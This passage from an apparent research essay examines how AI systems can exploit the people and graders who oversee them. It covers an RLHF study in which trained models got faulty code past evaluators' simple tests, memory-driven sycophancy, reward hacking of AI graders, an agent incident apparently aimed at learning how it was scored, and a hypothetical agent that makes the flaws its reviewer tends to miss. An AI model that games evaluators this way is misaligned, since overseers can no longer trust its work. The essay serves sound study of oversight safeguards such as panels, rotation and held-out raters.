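| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

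Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved of them more. In the first reading test, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they weren't being lazy.

The programming reward was effectively a profile of the evaluators. In a pilot, the researchers found that evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). After training, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests. This is Ben's case from earlier, except that the model learned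 the habits of a group rather than one person.

Later work has considerably weakened the study's evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code and found that the reading model usually received only the start of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that excerpt didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right.

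Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two tests. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

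According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. They have a point about the reward models, since a rater with three minutes can't read a long story either. But hiding the story from the model that has to answer is hard to defend, and a developer who noticed this would fix it.

The human results still apply to the models that Wen and colleagues trained, which did get more wrong answers past careful people. Ordinary training may not have the same effect. The corrected experiment suggests that a model that can earn approval by being right will often do so. The danger is greater when the task is too hard for the model or when the rater can't check the answer. Raters who oversee advanced systems will often be unable to check.

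### Do memory and user profiles increase sycophancy?

The model in Wen's study had no prior information about its evaluators, but many assistants now store information about their users. In 2025 OpenAI said that this memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Several research teams have since measured memory's effect on sycophancy.

Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, and each student sent an average of 90 queries. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and used another model to judge whether the answers too readily cleared the user of wrongdoing. Adding a memory profile of the student increased such answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

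Some of the increase in agreeableness had nothing to do with the individual user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an invented conversation. Long conversations may make some models more agreeable regardless of what is said.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these effects more clearly. They wrote about 3,300 messages in the voices of fictional users to invite undeserved agreement, and tested 14 models on them. Placing the matching user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

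The way a system stores its memories matters too. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, invented conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with three commercial memory systems:

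| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0's notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS's notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep's notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

A full conversation contains both the user's mistake and the assistant's correction, but the notes often included only the mistake. When the user admitted the mistake, the switching rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42% to 7%. With accurate notes, the models corrected 72% to 87% of their wrong answers on moral questions.

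Most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, but a model might still treat a note about someone's values as a request to apply them. The science questions are therefore a clearer test of whether memory makes models less truthful, and the increase on those was only about 2 points.

Two other benchmarks describe the forms this takes. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a model claims to remember something it has no memory of because the user refers to it. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with a user's stored belief, flattering their identity and deferring to their claimed expertise. Deference is the most worrying for oversight, because the people who check specialised AI work are usually experts. A system that has stored a reviewer's credentials and opinions may repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

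Together, these studies show that personal information can make many models agree more than they should, although some models hardly change. But the studies didn't measure approval. In *PRISM-X*, discussed earlier, adding a written profile made answers less popular. A system can therefore become more sycophantic towards someone without pleasing them more.

### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

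Persuasion experiments measure how tailoring affects people. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had an advantage in online debates when given personal data about its opponent. This seemed to confirm a common fear about AI and personal data.

A much larger study found that personalisation made AI models only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about a political issue and measured their opinions on a 100-point scale before and after. They tried three ways of using personal data: adding it to the model's instructions, training on it, and using a personalised reward model to choose among possible replies. Personalisation increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point.

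That is about a twentieth of the 8.3-point effect of a model that was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. For open-source models, using an ordinary reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies also added 2.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

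The debate format or the data the models received may explain why the two studies differ. The larger study deserves more weight in estimating the typical benefit because it tested several methods on many issues. It doesn't rule out a large effect for a few people, or from a profile much richer than a short questionnaire provides.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI needs no personal advantage to out-persuade skilled people. It moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

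The AI's advantage probably came from writing more: 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of participants, so it wasn't limited to one kind of person.

### What this says about trained raters

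The participants in all these experiments were members of the public, not raters at work, and they gave opinions on questions that often have no correct answer. A rater has instructions, may have expertise, and can sometimes check an answer against a source. Many raters also read a finished text instead of talking to the model, which probably makes them harder to persuade. In the 2025 study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

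Another difference makes raters more vulnerable. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about political opinions, but a rater's score enters the training data within minutes, so it makes no difference if the rater reconsiders months later.

The same study also found that participants could hardly tell when the AI was making things up, a task close to a rater's job. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Trained raters with time to check would probably do better, but raters working quickly through long answers, which contain more claims to check, might not.

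The personalised reward model in the 2025 study comes closest to tailoring output for a rater, because it chose replies according to how a particular person was likely to react. Its benefit was less than 1 point, about as small as the gain from knowing the individual in *PRISM-X*.

### Does general flattery matter more?

If flattery and long, confident answers work on almost everyone, individual profiles may seem like a distraction, and much of the evidence supports this objection. Neither OpenAI's update nor the models that misled Wen's evaluators needed information about individuals. Most of the improvement in *PRISM-X* also came from pooled training. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, general flattery is probably the larger problem today.

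In Chatbot Arena, people chose the less agreeable answer in about a fifth of comparisons. If some of those choices came from people who dislike flattery, a system that recognised these people could be blunt with them and flatter the rest. It would then win more approval than a system that flattered everyone, and the people most likely to complain about flattery wouldn't see any.

General flattery is also easier to discover than flattery tailored to one person. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days because the behaviour appeared across ordinary conversations. Behaviour aimed at 2% of users barely changes an average, as the therapy experiment showed. The small measured benefits of personalisation are averages too, so a large effect on a few people could go unnoticed.

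Those few people may matter most for oversight. A company might rely on a handful of specialists to approve its riskiest AI work, and an agent that works with them every day could learn a great deal about them. Agents may also seek out such information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident seemed to have acted mainly to learn how they were scored.

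Suppose two specialists share the job of reviewing an agent's code. One misses 5% of security flaws and 30% of privacy flaws, and the other has the reverse rates. If the agent's flaws are split evenly between the two kinds, either reviewer misses 17.5% of them. If training on the specialists' approvals leads the agent to make mainly the kind of mistake that its assigned reviewer tends to miss, the share missed approaches 30%. This can happen without the agent flattering anyone, and the two reviewers' overall records would have looked equally good beforehand.

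## Which safeguards used by courts would work for people who oversee AI?

A company could protect the two code reviewers in that example without making either of them more careful. Once the agent has learned which kind of mistake each reviewer tends to miss, the share of its flaws that gets through depends on how the company organises the reviews:

| Arrangement | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
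| The agent knows its reviewer while writing the code | 30% |
| The company draws a reviewer at random once the code is finished | 17.5% |
| The same, but the agent can send rejected code unchanged to the other reviewer | 33.5% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 1.5% |

The last two figures hold only if the reviewers miss flaws independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, up to 5% could get past both.

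### Random assignment

Random assignment in court stops litigants from choosing their judge, but not from tailoring their arguments to the judge they get. A company can do better by picking the reviewer at random after the agent has finished, so that the agent doesn't know whom it is writing for. This won't work for a reviewer who spends days answering the agent's questions and correcting its drafts, but the company could randomly pick somebody else to give the final approval.

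The draw also has to be final. An agent that can resubmit rejected work to a new reviewer has the same second chance as a plaintiff who drops a suit and files it again. In the example, allowing this is worse than having no random draw. The company can prevent it by returning rejected work to whoever rejected it.

In AI oversight, though, the developer usually has more power to select raters than the system does. Choosing raters at random achieves little if the developer fills the pool with lenient people or drops those who give low scores.

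Random assignment also helps with audits because it makes adjudicators comparable. *Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) relied on effectively random assignment in almost all of China's divorce cases. The gap between women's and men's chances of getting a divorce was 1.2 percentage points more favourable to women before female judges than before male judges. Developers could look for similar biases by sending each rater a random sample of answers. A randomly chosen reviewer may not know the field, so specialised work should be randomly assigned only among qualified people.

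### Anonymity

Anonymity prevents tailoring to an individual. For AI, it means keeping names, account details and stored notes out of the material the system receives. It fails if other cues identify the person, and the anonymous peer reviews discussed earlier show that a rater's own writing can do this.

But anonymity doesn't have to be perfect, because a weak enough cue is useless to the system, as in the example of the two raters with opposite tastes in length.

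Keeping reviewers anonymous prevents the system from adapting to them in helpful ways, such as explaining a technical point to a reviewer who is new to the subject. Anonymity therefore suits paid rating and final approvals better than everyday assistants.

### Panels

A panel makes tailoring harder because an answer has to suit several people at once. How much it helps depends on whether the members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people.

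A panel of k members is worth roughly this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between the members' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth less than 2.6.

The nine-member panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Established methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

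Some of the errors may be defensible readings, since a third of the items were the ones people disagreed on most. But the panel was also worth only two effective votes when it had to choose the better of two answers, a task much closer to rating. People were more independent of each other than the models were. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three datasets.

Developers have tried the same idea with reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several almost always worked better than using one. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, simple averaging could still fail, but more cautious rules, such as using only the lowest score, held up better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models worked better when the models differed from the start of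 their training than when they differed only in the final stage. But systems could still earn high scores for poor answers when all the reward models made the same kind of error.

Newer work explains why. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each grader's error into a part that all the graders share and a part of its own. Suppose the variance of a grader's error, a measure of how widely it spreads, is 1, of which 0.4 is shared. The variance left after averaging J graders is

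0.4 + 0.6 / J

Nine graders reduce it from 1 to 0.47, and a thousand reduce it only to 0.40.

Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone, including how much the graders disagree, cannot reveal the error they share. If every grader overrates confident answers by one point, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers really were one point better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as questions with checkable answers.

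Shared errors matter more when a system can search for high scores. If it picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is at most

√(2v ln K)

where v measures the spread of the averaged error. This assumes that very large errors are rare and that the graders aren't simply too generous to every answer. Going from 4 candidates to 32 raises the limit by 58%.

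In a test on school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a weak generator. About 40% of the problems had at least one correct answer to choose from, but choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for only 10% of the problems. Single reward models did about 3 percentage points worse on average. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

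Panels therefore protect better against work tailored to one rater than against work that exploits habits raters share. Panels also cost more, and requiring unanimity blocks more good work. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound code, independently of each other, 19% of sound code fails to get both approvals.

### Written reasons and appeal

Having to explain a decision can make an adjudicator less open to irrelevant influences, and so harder to exploit. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on judges in China. A biasing stimulus had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding than on those who decided immediately. Making judges pause to think worked about as well, so the time may matter more than the writing. When somebody else wrote the reasons, the bias grew stronger. A rater who picks a score and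 then asks a chatbot to explain it may therefore get no protection.

Reasons are less useful to someone who checks the decision later. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify improperly influenced decisions. An auditor who read only the reasons could miss the bias.

Written reasons also conflict with anonymity, because they give the system samples of the rater's writing and often explicit statements of what the rater values. Developers could still require written reasons and keep them from the system, but they would then lose a source of detailed training feedback.

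An appeal lets someone else correct a decision that was won by tailoring a case to the decision-maker. Courts can rely on the losing side to appeal. But when a rater approves a bad answer, usually nobody knows they have lost anything. Patent examination has a similar gap, since an applicant can appeal a rejection but has no reason to appeal a patent that is too broad. An appeal procedure for AI work would therefore mostly correct wrongful rejections.

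To find wrongful approvals, a developer has to re-examine a random sample of approved work. If the agent's code contains 1,000 flaws of the kind its first reviewer tends to miss, 300 get through. If the company sent a tenth of the approved code to the other reviewer, that reviewer would see about 30 of those flaws and catch 28 or 29. This would stop few of the flaws, but nearly all of those caught would be of one kind, so the company would learn what its first reviewer tends to miss.

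### Rotation

Rotating adjudicators limits how long anyone can use a profile of them and makes it harder for them to grow too close to the people they check. Company auditors are the best-known example. American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years. European Union rules require companies such as listed firms and banks to change their audit firm, usually after ten years. The evidence on whether changing firms improves audits is mixed. A new firm has less reason to defend old judgements, but it knows the company less well and may miss something its predecessor would have found odd.

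Terms of five or ten years would be far too long for people who oversee AI. In the example with two types of rater, five test answers gave the system three-quarters of the possible gain. Rotation helps only if the reviewer changes before the system has learned much about them, or if the system keeps no information when the reviewer changes. Otherwise, an agent that works with the same four reviewers in turn will eventually have a record of all four.

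Rotating graders cancels differences in strictness better than drawing them at random. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five language models grade one another's answers and treated the average of all five graders as the correct ranking. They then compared three ways to assign only five grades per question. The wrong model came first in 51% of repeated trials with a single grader, 33% with graders drawn at random, and 20% with graders who took equal turns. Equal turns worked better than a random draw because a random draw can give a harsh grader more than its share of the grades. Rotation doesn't remove a bias that all five graders share, because that bias is also in the average.

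Human raters could take equal turns in the same way. But a fixed order would let a system predict who comes next, so the developer should shuffle the order or keep it hidden.

### A test with held-out raters

These safeguards can make tailoring harder, but a developer also needs to know whether it is happening. One way to find out is to ask held-out raters, whose judgements the system had no chance to learn from. The test has three steps:

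1. The developer produces two answers to each of a set of prompts. One comes from a system that has learned from the target rater's judgements or has notes about that person. The other comes from the same system without this information.
2. The target rater and a group of held-out raters judge both answers under the same instructions, without knowing which is which.
3. The developer compares the target's approval with the others' approval, for the tailored answers and again for the untailored ones.

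Suppose these are the results:

| | Target rater approves | Held-out raters approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored answers | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Untailored answers | 66% | 64% | 2 points |

The excess is (80 − 62) − (66 − 64) = 16 percentage points. Subtracting the second gap accounts for the target already being slightly more lenient than the others. Tailoring raised the target's approval rate by 14 points and lowered the others' by 2.

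The test needs a fair amount of data. If each of the four percentages is based on 100 judgements, chance alone would typically move the excess by about 9 points. If each is based on about 260, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 16 points.

An excess doesn't prove that the system is exploiting anybody. If the target likes short answers and the others like long ones, a system that writes short answers for the target will produce an excess without doing anything wrong.

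Questions with checkable answers help separate taste from error. Suppose 70% of the tailored answers and 70% of the untailored answers are correct. The target approved 80 of every 100 tailored answers, so at least 10 of those approvals went to wrong answers. The 66 approvals of untailored answers could all have gone to correct ones. If the instructions ask for accuracy, a taste for short answers doesn't justify approving a wrong one. A developer should therefore also calculate the excess for wrong answers alone.

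The test can miss a weakness that the held-out raters share with the target. If the system uses flattery that everyone enjoys, approval rises in both groups and the excess stays small. Questions with checkable answers help here too, because they can show that both groups are approving more wrong answers. Raters are also no longer held out once their scores enter the training data, so the developer needs a supply of new ones.

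Nobody appears to have run this test on the paid raters of a commercial model. The nearest evidence comes from AI graders. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained systems to score well with a small AI grader, then had a stronger one score them. When the small grader gave verdicts without reasoning first, the systems' scores from it kept rising, while their scores from the stronger grader fell very low. When the small grader did reason first, the systems' scores from the stronger grader peaked higher but still declined as training went on.

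*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested a training method whose grading rules change as the system improves. The method kept its lead over the alternatives on four benchmarks when GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the evaluator. This is good evidence that the gain didn't depend on one evaluator's quirks, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both evaluators share.

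Checking AI graders' verdicts against people's gives stronger evidence. In a small comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI graders preferred a trained system to the original in 56.7% to 62.0% of cases, while the majority of human raters did so in 50.7%. The humans declared more ties, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that training pleased the AI graders more than people. Excluding ties, the trained system won 85% of the human verdicts and 83% of the AI graders' majority verdicts.

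### Public audit and raters' privacy

A public audit could expose tailoring that the developer missed or preferred not to report. But outside auditors would need rater IDs, which available preference data often lack. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that records of how tasks reached raters are often missing too.

Publishing those records would also expose the raters. A list of someone's judgements can reveal their politics, religion or health. A developer could use a ranking of raters to drop those whose scores it disliked, much as the Trump administration fired immigration judges with high grant rates. Replacing names with codes helps, but a rater's comments or unusual expertise may still identify them.

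A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent auditor see coded records and publish only overall results, such as the average excess and how widely it varies between raters. The public would have to trust the auditor, but wouldn't need to know anything about individual raters. Raters should also know before they start that someone may analyse their judgements this way.

### Would AI graders solve the problem?

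An AI grader doesn't get tired, and it has no career to threaten or privacy to protect. It may also follow rules more closely than people do, as GPT-4o did in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran's experiment with the war crimes appeal.

GPT-4o differed most from the 31 federal judges when precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant. It upheld the conviction in all 25 attempts, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite verdict, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

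Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of these runs the decisions were closer to law students' than to judges'. But AI models can respond to sympathy too. Of the eight runs with models that could read the full documents, three favoured the sympathetic defendant, as the judges had, and one favoured the unsympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it read summaries of the longest documents. By their description, though, those details were only in the statement of facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

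They conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge because it decided like students, who are less qualified than judges. That doesn't follow here, since students may be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore sympathy when the law makes it irrelevant. But the worry behind the conclusion is reasonable, because a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid a terrible result that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

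Likewise, a strict grader is useful when its instructions are good, but it will also enforce bad ones. For example, the written rules for supportiveness described earlier penalised answers that challenged the user, and a human rater might have ignored those rules.

A developer also can't rely on an AI grader's explanation to find such problems. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that AI models had applied the rules without a mistake in a second legal experiment, where human judges were inconsistent. He also said it wasn't clear that the models' stated reasons had led to their decisions.

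Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI graders. Two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. When Qwen judged each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without position bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no such bias.

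Newer AI graders are less affected by the order of the answers they compare. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) changed details that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many verdicts changed beyond those that change anyway when a grader sees the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two language models from 2024, but at most 6 for each of five models from 2026. An emotional tone or an invented citation still influenced the newer models.

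They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models, and each was biased in at least three of the twelve tests. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Part of that fall may be justified, because the rewriting could also have made the answer less clear. Marking down an answer for an invented citation may also be good judgement.

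The evidence on whether graders favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between an answer's length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five graders preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. A developer would have to test a grader on the task it will be used for, because a grader with a reputation for being unbiased may still be biased on that task.

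Some of these biases are easy to remove. A developer can cancel a preference for one position by showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. Models are also far easier to test than people. Lukassen and colleagues sent each typed decision model more than 45,000 requests, which is more than any human rater would agree to answer.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. Largely the same prompts led typed decision models and the 2026 language models to change their verdicts, with a correlation of 0.95, so replacing one grader with another may change less than a developer expects. Using one grader everywhere treats every answer alike, but a system in training then has only one set of weaknesses to learn, and an error that gets past the grader once will probably do so every time. Different people make some different mistakes, so a developer who relies on AI graders for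 most of the work should still have people check a random sample.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

A rater, like a patent examiner, usually has no opposing lawyer to point out what a tailored argument leaves out. A developer could have a second AI system criticise the first one's answers, but the critic may miss the same problems the first system does. If the critic is trained on the same rater's approval, it may also learn to win that approval.

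Raters also produce far more feedback than judges produce decisions. An immigration judge can take months to reach the 100 asylum decisions that TRAC requires for a report. A rater who compares 30 pairs of answers an hour passes 100 in less than four hours. This volume makes profiles of raters more accurate, but it also makes testing practical. At that speed, the target rater would need about 17 hours to make their share of the judgments in the held-out test, which is 520.

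The biggest difference from courts is that an AI developer controls both the system and its overseers. It trains the system, and it also chooses, pays and instructs the raters and assigns their work. A litigant with that much power over a court would not need to profile the judge. This control lets a developer hide raters' identities or select reviewers late without waiting for a new law. But the developer also has a commercial reason to accept high approval scores without investigating what produced them, and no independent body like a court administration checks how raters are assigned.

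A ban on profiling, like the one in France, could forbid developers from training a separate reward model on each paid rater or supplying a system with notes on its reviewers. Such a rule would be easy to write but hard to enforce without access to the developer's records.

A ban on profiling also couldn't bind a trained model, which can learn that certain prompts go with certain tastes even if nobody at the company intends it or knows about it. A ban on deliberate profiling would miss this, while one that also covered effects, as the French ban does, would apply. But someone would first have to measure the effect, so the law would need an exception for tests with held-out raters, which also compare individual raters.
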